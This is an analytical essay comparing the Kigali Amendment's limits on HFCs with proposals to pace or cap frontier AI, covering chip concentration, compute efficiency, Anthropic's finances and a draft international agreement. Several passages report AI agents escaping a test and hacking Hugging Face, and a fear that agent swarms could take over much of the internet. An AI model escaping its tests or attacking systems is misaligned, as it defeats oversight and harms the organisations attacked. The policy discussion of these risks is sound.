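In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to limit HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced many CFCs. The United States ratified it, despite having rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which also covered HFCs. Because both treaties tried to limit the same chemicals, this is the closest case to a controlled comparison, though HFCs were always going to be easier to limit than carbon dioxide.

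### How the replacements became a problem

Carmakers began using HFC-134a in air conditioners in the early 1990s, and makers of home air conditioners later moved to R-410A, a blend of two HFCs. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a causes about 1,430 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and R-410A about 2,090 times. CFCs cause even more warming, so the switch slowed warming at first. But by 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate, it would double every five to seven years.

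The Secretariat says that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It also says the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by 2050. That looks too high, because emissions rising steadily between those two levels would total only about 86 billion tonnes over the thirty years, and most developing countries do not have to make their first cut until 2029. Most of the benefit probably comes later. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) reports a scientific estimate that full compliance would avoid 0.3–0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

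### Seven years of resistance

Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states, proposed adding HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal later that year. India and the Gulf states resisted formal negotiations for years, at first with support from China and Brazil.

India argued that HFCs do not harm ozone and therefore belonged in the climate talks. It had good reason to prefer those talks, because Kyoto had set no limits for developing countries. Supporters of the amendment answered that the ozone treaty had created the demand for HFCs, and that the 1985 Vienna Convention covers changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

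India also worried about who owned the replacements. Honeywell and DuPont (whose refrigerant business became Chemours in 2015) had developed HFOs, a new family of refrigerants that break down within days and cause very little warming, and held important patents on them. The HFO for car air conditioners cost many times as much as HFC-134a. Indian companies were already making HFCs, while many Indian factories had not yet finished phasing out HCFCs. An early limit on HFCs would have forced them to switch again and buy from American firms. India's concern was partly about relative gains, because it could expect American companies to profit from the treaty at its expense.

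The Gulf states doubted that the replacements would cool buildings properly in extreme heat. They also export oil, so they probably disliked the precedent of binding climate limits. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and India were among the countries that still stressed how difficult the HFC cuts are, especially in hot countries, and asked for adequate funding.

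China moved first, in June 2013, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed to work together on HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. India submitted its own proposal in 2015, with much later deadlines. By then the disagreement was mainly about dates and money, which negotiators could compromise on more easily than the choice of treaty.

### The bargain of October 2016

Delegates reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, at 7:45 a.m. on 15 October 2016, after talking all night. They divided countries into four groups.

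| Group | Examples | Baseline years for HFC use | First limit | First cut for developing countries | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | United States, EU, Japan | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | – | 85% by 2036 |
| Five former Soviet states | Russia, Kazakhstan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | – | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | China, Brazil | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
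| Later developing group | India, Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

The amendment limits HFCs by the warming they cause, not by their weight. A factory that fills air conditioners with 100 tonnes of R-410A a year uses the equivalent of about 209,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Switching to the same weight of R-32, an HFC which causes less warming, would lower that to 67,500 tonnes. Under the treaty's rules, the factory would have cut its HFC use by 68% without making fewer air conditioners.

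The baselines were generous. A developing country's baseline is its average HFC use plus 65% of its earlier baseline for HCFCs, because it was still replacing HCFCs with HFCs. If its average HFC use and its HCFC baseline are both 100 units, the freeze is at 165 and the first cut lowers the limit to 148.5, nearly 50% above the country's actual HFC use in the baseline years. The generous baselines made the amendment easy to accept but postponed much of its effect.

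India and the Gulf states won other concessions besides a later start. Countries with very hot summers can delay the limits by four years for some types of air conditioner. According to an industry summary, *Kigali Amendment*, a review before 2028 will consider a further two-year delay for the later group if demand grows fast enough. The parties also agreed that the Multilateral Fund could pay for patents and royalties. This addressed India's complaint about buying foreign technology, and the later dates gave some patents time to expire.

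### A trade ban that has not started

The amendment extends to HFCs the treaty's ban on trade with non-parties, but only from 1 January 2033. Negotiators required at least 70 ratifications before the ban could begin, so that members would not cut themselves off from most of the world. By 2033, even India will have had to make its first HFC reduction.

allAfrica reported in November 2026 that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified, which leaves 22 outside. Three of these, Iran, Iraq and Qatar, belong to the later group. The others include Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Algeria and several small island states. All 176 joined before the ban applied to anyone, so it cannot have punished them into joining. Some may have joined because they expected it, and exporters had a clear date to plan for. But Kigali is weaker evidence for trade restrictions than its high membership suggests.

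The parties have since used trade rules against a member as well. In November 2025, they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had done so, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. North Korea trades so little that this cost the other members almost nothing. The suspension therefore does not show how they would treat a large exporter that broke the rules.

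### American companies ask for limits

By 2016, HFCs had become a low-margin commodity, as CFCs had been for DuPont in the 1980s. American manufacturers complained that Chinese competitors were selling HFCs below a fair price, and the United States imposed anti-dumping duties on Chinese HFC blends in 2016 and on HFC-134a in 2017. A limit on HFCs would move customers from a product that China could make cheaply to a substitute that American companies had patented.

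Equipment makers supported the amendment too, since they had invested in appliances that could use the new refrigerants. Two trade associations, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI) and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, commissioned a study of what ratification would do for their industry. The Alliance, under an earlier name, had lobbied against limits on CFCs.

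JMS Consulting and Inforum, an economic research group, published the study in 2018. They estimated that by 2027 ratification would create 33,000 American manufacturing jobs, raise exports by $5 billion a year and reduce imports by nearly $7 billion. They expected the American share of world exports in the industry to rise from 7.2% to 9% with ratification and fall to 6.2% without it.

These figures probably overstate the effect of ratifying. Other countries were going to buy replacements whether or not the United States joined, and American firms could have sold to them. The trade ban cannot explain the difference either, because it starts six years after the study's forecast ends. The new jobs may also partly replace jobs in other industries, if customers pay more for cooling and spend less elsewhere. Still, the industry's position contrasted with the warnings about Kyoto. In 1997, senators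 heard that a climate treaty would destroy more than a million jobs, whereas now an affected industry was telling them that one would create jobs.

### From a domestic law to the Senate vote

Support for the amendment crossed party lines. In November 2017, five months after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, his administration endorsed Kigali and said it had begun the ratification process (Hillbrand 2017, *Montreal Protocol Birthday Talks End on Upbeat Note*). But Trump never sent the amendment to the Senate.

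Congress first passed a domestic law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020, which requires an 85% cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036, the same as Kigali. Its main Senate sponsors were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell makes refrigerants, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) attributes the bipartisan support to the spread of such manufacturers across the country.

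Imports count toward the AIM Act's limit, so foreign producers cannot make up for the reduced supply with cheap HFCs. The EPA also gives companies production and import allowances for free, mostly based on past sales. A company with allowances can profit from the higher price of scarce HFCs while it builds a market for replacements, so critics had some reason to call this a subsidy to established firms.

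On 21 September 2022, the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. The AIM Act already bound American companies, so ratification added little to their costs. Joining would also spare them the trade ban in 2033, so a rule that negotiators had first written to bring in reluctant countries became an argument for the United States to ratify.

Kigali also came close to meeting the conditions the Senate had set before Kyoto. It set dated limits for China and India, though later than those for developed countries, and manufacturers expected to gain. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had warned against Kyoto, supported ratification. Rivalry with China persisted, however, and before approving the amendment, senators voted 96–0 to declare that China should not count as a developing country under the treaty.

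The Senate's record also makes the vote less surprising. Hillbrand notes that the Senate had approved the original Montreal Protocol and every amendment before Kigali. Senators who distrusted climate treaties could treat this one as the next step in an arrangement that industry already knew.

### The dispute over American rules in 2026

The AIM Act shrinks the total supply of HFCs each period and lets the EPA decide when particular products must stop using the HFCs with the strongest warming effect. That second power is now in dispute. In May 2026, the EPA delayed limits on new supermarket systems and cold-storage warehouses from 2026 or 2027 to 2032. Until then, new supermarket systems may use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, instead of the 150 or 300 times allowed under the delayed limits. Food retailers had complained that substitutes were scarce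 and too expensive, according to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026).

The EPA expects savings of $976 million by 2050, but Chemnick reports that it did not count the effect on companies that had invested in replacements. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance, says the delay rewards foreign firms that kept their old products. "You're punishing those companies that did invest," he says. HillPhoenix, which makes refrigeration equipment that uses carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to meet the original deadlines. Such companies now worry that weaker regulation will make them less competitive.

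The delay also does not stop the supply of HFCs from shrinking. Supermarkets that keep buying HFCs compete for them with people repairing home air conditioners. HARDI (2026), a trade association of equipment distributors, says the EPA's own analysis projects that American refrigerant prices will be 12–24% higher by 2029 as a result.

HARDI and two contractors' associations sued the EPA in June, and *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (Gray, 2026) reports further lawsuits by several states and NRDC. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is also suing, but because it thinks the delay did not go far enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). Industry support for limits therefore depends on what each firm sells and whether it has already paid for the change.

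The law itself has held up so far. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's powers under the AIM Act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). The EPA can change deadlines for supermarkets, but only Congress can remove the 85% cut.

### HFC-23, a by-product with no customers

Almost every party has met its first HFC targets, and the Ozone Secretariat says world production and consumption peaked in 2023. These findings rely on data reported by countries. For HFC-23, atmospheric measurements differ greatly from what countries report.

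HFC-23 is mainly a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. A tonne of it causes about 14,800 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Since 2020, Kigali has required parties to destroy it as far as practicable. According to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), global emissions fell from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, which was still five times the amount countries had reported for 2021.

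The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* puts the gap in 2023 at 11,400–12,800 tonnes and finds that known sources other than HCFC-22 production do not explain it. That much HFC-23 has the same warming effect as roughly 170–190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the Netherlands emits in a year. NRDC cites studies suggesting that eastern and northern China could account for 20–50% of the gap. In 2025, one delegation proposed that the scientists look specifically at eastern China, but others objected and the final decision left the region out.

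Companies had earlier been paid to destroy HFC-23 through Kyoto's overpriced credits for industrial gases. The market for those credits ended in 2015, about when reported and measured emissions began to diverge sharply. The Montreal Protocol's technical panel noted the coincidence but called any link speculative, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Still, companies have an incentive to release the gas, because doing so is cheaper than destroying it and monitoring stations can rarely identify the factory. A company that gives up an ordinary HFC can sell a replacement, but one that destroys HFC-23 pays to run an incinerator and gains no customers.

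### Does success with HFCs carry over to carbon dioxide?

HFCs are a small part of the climate problem. The Secretariat projected 4.26 billion tonnes for 2050, which it compares to almost 8% of world emissions in 2025. On the same basis, the 2020 level of 1.45 billion tonnes is less than 3%. HFCs are also cheap to replace. The Fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million each. Even its whole budget is tiny compared with the climate finance governments have promised.

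Kigali therefore differs from Kyoto in both its cost and its levers, and comparing the two agreements cannot fully separate the effects of each. But Kigali does weaken the argument that climate agreements fail because voters and senators will not accept binding limits for a distant, worldwide benefit. Cutting HFCs does not prevent skin cancer, as the original ozone treaty's cuts did, and most of the climate benefit of American cuts goes to people in other countries. The EPA estimated in 2021 that the AIM Act's cuts would bring net benefits of about $270 billion by 2050, but it counted climate damage worldwide. Sunstein's account implies that the United States should have been less eager to join Kigali than it was to join the original treaty. It joined anyway, because its costs were low and its manufacturers expected to profit.

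The evidence is strongest for two of the levers, substitutes and payments. American companies came to support limits when they had new products to sell, and India's terms included money for technology as well as extra time. The small number of producers probably made it easier for governments to write and monitor the rules, but there were also few producers during the years of deadlock.

Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho, two advocates of the ozone treaty, propose methane as the next test, calling in The New Indian Express for a binding agreement on leaks from oil and gas operations. The International Energy Agency estimates that existing technology could eliminate about three-quarters of these emissions, and companies could sell much of the gas they save. Few substantial climate measures are as cheap. But methane leaks are as easy to hide from official reports as HFC-23 emissions, and a ban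 on methane-intensive fuel would require buyers to know how each producer operates its wells.

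## The makers of AI chips and frontier models, and whether a safer substitute exists

Like CFCs and HFCs, frontier AI has few producers. It is much less clear that they could sell something safer instead.

### From lithography machines to frontier models

Some stages of the AI supply chain are more concentrated than CFC production was. The table gives approximate positions in 2025 and 2026.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration |
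|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon | ASML (Netherlands) | The only commercial supplier |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung and Intel | TSMC makes about 90% |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | These three make nearly all of it |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and AMD | Nvidia's chips supply well over half of AI computing power |
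| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a few others | About 75% of known capacity in the United States and 15% in China (2025) |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Usually a few months apart |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that favours an international halt. He thinks governments could track new AI chips fairly easily because so few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to find, but most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

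The main CFC producers were in the United States, Europe and Japan, so each side in the negotiations had factories to limit. The advanced chip industry is almost entirely in the United States and friendly countries. These countries can therefore deny chips to China, which gives China a strong reason to build its own industry.

The gaps between frontier developers are smaller. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google says a model it released in November 2026 ranks first on one index of coding ability. The same article reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American frontier models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese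 ones.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone. If China paused too, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore settle most of an agreement, but it would not work for long unless others joined.

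### Chinese chips, cheaper training and published models

China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines. It exposes each layer several times with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling several million. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced a working chip.

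Chips are also spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Most are still in American data centres, but Barnett points out that the number of untracked chips matters more than that share. If governments monitored 95% of the world's chips, the other 5% might still be enough for a large training run.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability is also falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. The table applies this range to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming that chips do not improve and training takes the same time.

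| Years from now | Chips needed if compute falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,300 | 10,000 | 1,670 |
| 2 | 11,100 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | Fewer than 1 |

The range is too wide to give governments a deadline. But the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored, and 16 chips could train this model in about eight years at the slowest rate, or just over two at the fastest. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to inspect small businesses and homes. The ozone negotiators did not face this problem, because the cost of making CFCs was not falling by two-thirds every year.

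Barnett concludes that a limit lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on AI research too. He rates efficiency gains as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method others have learned. Researchers are also finding ways to train one model across many small, scattered groups of chips, which would make a secret training run harder to spot.

Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, as cited in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

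The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, roughly what a laptop's drive holds. A country outside the ozone treaty had to keep making or buying CFCs, whereas a country outside an AI treaty would need only one copy of a published model. The small number of producers therefore helps governments limit the next generation of models, but does little to limit those already published.

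### Companies that depend on one product

CFCs made up about 2% of DuPont's sales and earned it little. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts that revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Yeni Safak reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

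Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, even if its business shrinks. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace, or about six years at its third-quarter pace. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts the total at up to $807 billion if cancellable contracts are included. A company with commitments this large would find it hard to stop improving its product.

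Anthropic's suppliers would lose money too. Google and Amazon rent it computing power and own shares in it. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's rival AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

OpenAI depends on its models in much the same way, while Google and Meta could fall back on advertising. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have been among the most prominent supporters of slowing down, which suggests that the share of a company's business at risk does not decide its willingness to accept limits.

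### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

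Employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It has 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The letter asks the American government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Regroup Playbook). The tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so a company could endorse the letter without agreeing to slow down.

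Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, and proposed three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

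Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. The limits on pace would need government support, partly because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk endorsed the essay. But Musk said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might prevent some misuse, but it would not stop companies from racing to build more powerful models or keep those models from escaping a test.

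In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve its security and make it behave as intended more reliably. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve the next one, with an exception for safety work (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also prefers limits based on what a model can do to a cap on training compute.

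### Does Anthropic want what DuPont wanted?

DuPont accepted a limit on CFCs as long as it also bound its rivals. Anthropic has a similar concern. According to Yeni Safak, the company warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the document to mean that the company will admit evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The six-week delay announced a month later went somewhat further than this reading would suggest.

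AI developers' commercial incentives differ from DuPont's, however. A cap on CFC output made CFCs scarce and raised their price, but a limit on new models does not make existing ones scarce, because a developer can serve more customers by running the same model on more chips. An AI developer can instead protect the period in which its model is better than anyone else's.

Suppose a developer releases a better model every six months, and rivals match each one four months later. For four of every six months, the developer can charge extra for having the best model.

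| Limit | Months between releases | Months until rivals catch up | Share of the time with the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Only this developer slows down | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Every developer takes half as long again | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | – | 4 | 0% after four months |

Slowing all AI developers equally preserves the leader's advantage, while capping capabilities ends it. Amodei's proposals fit this incentive well, since he asks for a waiting period but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He gives different reasons: that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

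He also claims that coordinated pacing does not have to sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. In the example, this is true only if the limit slows every important rival. An American law would leave Chinese developers free to catch up, which is partly why he wants to keep export controls on chips.

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its own position. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that the company asking for a slowdown is winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. European CFC producers were similarly suspicious of DuPont when it changed its position in 1986. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, but a start-up would still bear the full cost of complying once it neared the frontier, which is when it would begin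 to threaten Anthropic.

The delay is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere. It gave up at least six weeks in a close race without waiting for a law, while Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. DuPont, by contrast, kept selling CFCs until limits bound its rivals too. But on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic bases its business plan on AI that improves itself and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wants to slow this self-improvement. His fear may well be real, but Anthropic would still have strong commercial reasons not to hold back for long on its own.

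Unlike AI developers, DuPont could also expect to sell replacements, and a court had given its regulator a deadline to decide on new rules. Both gave it a reason to accept limits. The closest AI equivalent to that regulatory threat is a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes. A bill without a deadline puts much less pressure on a company.

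### Meta, the president and China

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Some Meta employees had signed the July letter. Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders and raise as much as $95 billion from investors, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A limit on the pace of AI development that kept companies in their existing order would suit Meta less than it would suit Anthropic.

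President Trump rejected a slowdown outright, saying "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. His administration later backed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. But a company can let evaluators in and still develop models as fast as it likes.

China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since he openly aims in his essay to keep the American lead. The two governments disagree about who should be ahead, and better inspections would not settle that.

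The American government was already pressing for limits on CFCs in 1986 and 1987 when the country's largest producer came to support them. In 2026, two of the largest AI producers have asked for limits, but the president has refused. Anthropic can delay its own models, but it cannot make Meta or Google do the same, let alone a Chinese developer.

### Narrow AI systems

To replace CFCs, chemists could look for molecules that still worked as refrigerants but contained less chlorine or none. A substitute for frontier AI would have to keep what customers pay for and remove what makes the models dangerous.

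One possible safer substitute is narrow AI, meaning systems trained for a single kind of task. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and has saved biologists years of laboratory work, but it cannot write software or plan a cyberattack. Other narrow systems forecast the weather or read medical scans. Hospitals, drug companies and weather services could get much of what they want from AI by using narrow systems.

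Anthropic's customers could not switch so easily. They use Claude for coding, research, analysis and other complex work, often within the same job. Replacing it would take many separate systems, each with its own training data, and some tasks are too varied for any of them. As with coal and solar power, the companies that lost the old business might not be the ones selling the replacements.

A model trained on a narrow range of data can also be dangerous. One that only writes code could help to attack computers or build more powerful AI, and one that only designs proteins might help somebody make a toxin. Regulators would therefore have to judge each subject separately.

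### Existing models

Governments could instead let people keep using existing models and prohibit the training of more capable ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues would do this by capping the training of a new model at 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many to train. Companies could keep running it but not train another model on that scale, though more efficient methods might eventually produce an equally good one within the limit.

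For most customers, this would be the closest substitute, since they would keep what they have now and give up only future improvements. Some of those improvements could matter a great deal. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Developers would lose much more. Once rivals had caught up with the best permitted model, they would all be selling much the same thing, and competition would push prices toward the cost of running it. Yeni Safak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI already fell by 97% from the end of 2024 to late 2026. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, thinks even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing as fast as it has. The industry as a whole might survive a freeze, though Anthropic could still struggle to pay for $417 billion of computing power.

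This substitute also becomes less safe the later a freeze begins. Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he judges that they cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Amodei, writing in September, feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. A freeze in 2028 would leave customers with better products than a freeze in 2026, but if Amodei is right, those products might already be too dangerous to leave in use.

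### More time for safety research

Slower development would give customers the same improvements, only later. Developers could keep their relative positions if they all slowed down equally. Of the three options, this is the easiest for the companies to accept and the only one that Amodei proposes.

He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, meaning how reliably AI systems do what their developers intend. He argues that the delay would have been pointless in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study.

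However, nobody knows whether the research would succeed in that time. DuPont could estimate in 1986 how long CFC substitutes would take because chemists already knew which molecules to try. AI researchers have no equivalent list. Scher and colleagues think the work could take decades, and other critics of the November proposals told Common Dreams that the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Slowing down is probably still worthwhile, but it would only give researchers time to look for a substitute.

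### Do customers need more capable models?

On a pessimistic view of substitutes, the dangerous property of frontier AI, its general capability, is also what developers sell. Anthropic's description of its pricing as "pay-for-intelligence" supports this view. Amodei similarly writes that AI captures the power of cognition and can therefore do great good and great harm, like the human mind. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a company's software can usually also find one to attack. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people sometimes get around the refusals, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove them.

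The opposite view is that most of AI's commercial value requires no further scaling. Many businesses have barely begun to use the models already on sale, and drafting letters or answering customers' questions does not require a system that can do original research.

Figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, give both views some support. In August 2026, open models processed more than half of its text traffic, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to use cheaper models, often a few months behind the best, for most of their traffic, and pay far more for the best models on the hardest tasks. Vercel's customers write software, so they probably need advanced models more than most businesses do.

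Anthropic's reliance on models less than six months old partly reflects competition, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that customers need constant improvement. Customers move to the newest Claude because it is available, and would switch to OpenAI or Google if Anthropic stopped releasing new models. If every developer stopped, most customers would presumably keep buying the models they already used. A shared limit would therefore hurt customers much less than stopping alone would hurt a single company, and existing models could be an adequate substitute for a large part of the market.

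Safer models that are available to everyone are a poor substitute for frontier models when a government wants an advantage over a rival. A hospital is no worse off if other hospitals use the same model, but an army or intelligence agency gains little from a model that its opponent also has.

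## Chip bans and payments in proposals to limit frontier AI

The other two measures in the Montreal Protocol were a ban on trade with countries outside the treaty and payments to poorer countries inside it. Both have counterparts in proposals for AI. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which would allow only members to buy AI chips. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it, but they offer it as a goal to work toward.

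### The draft's limits and its staged start

The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of the council that runs it. The rules for training a new model would depend on how many calculations the training takes.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Unrestricted |

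Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The next table shows what hidden chips could do, assuming that each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 22 kilowatts |
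| 750 | 7 hours | 1 month | 1 megawatt |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 140 megawatts |

A developer with 16 chips would need about four years to reach the prohibited level, which gives inspectors time to find it, but a developer with a few hundred would need only a few months.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the calculations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. One more improvement that large would let a developer stay within the cap and match a model that took 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, more than DeepSeek-R1 took.

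Governments would adopt these measures in stages, beginning with transparency and other steps to build trust, then adding restrictions as political support grew. The ozone treaty also developed in stages, and each cut became easier to accept as substitutes for CFCs improved. With AI, however, a slow start leaves governments with more to monitor, because chips are spreading and training methods are becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

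The limits would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Governments would want to know who decides when to end them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed eight comparable agreements or groups of agreements, including the ozone treaties, and found none with specific conditions for ending altogether. The ozone treaty hardly needs such conditions, because few people will want to use CFCs again. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. But if companies expected the limits to end on a known date, they could spend the time preparing to race again.

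### How the chip rule compares with Article 4

| | Montreal Protocol, Article 4 | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to non-parties | Ban on CFCs and other controlled chemicals | Ban on AI chips |
| Equipment for making them | Parties discourage exports and don't subsidise them | Ban on chipmaking equipment |
| Imports from non-parties | Ban on the chemicals and on listed products | Economic sanctions if needed |
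| Non-parties that obey the limits anyway | Parties may trade with them | No exception in the basic rule |
| Non-parties that go ahead regardless | No further penalty | Stronger measures to disrupt their work |

The ban on equipment would constrain non-parties far more than its counterpart in the ozone treaty did. Several developing countries had already built their own CFC factories, but a country that wants to make advanced chips needs machines that only a few companies can supply. Without those machines, most non-parties could not replace the missing chips for many years.

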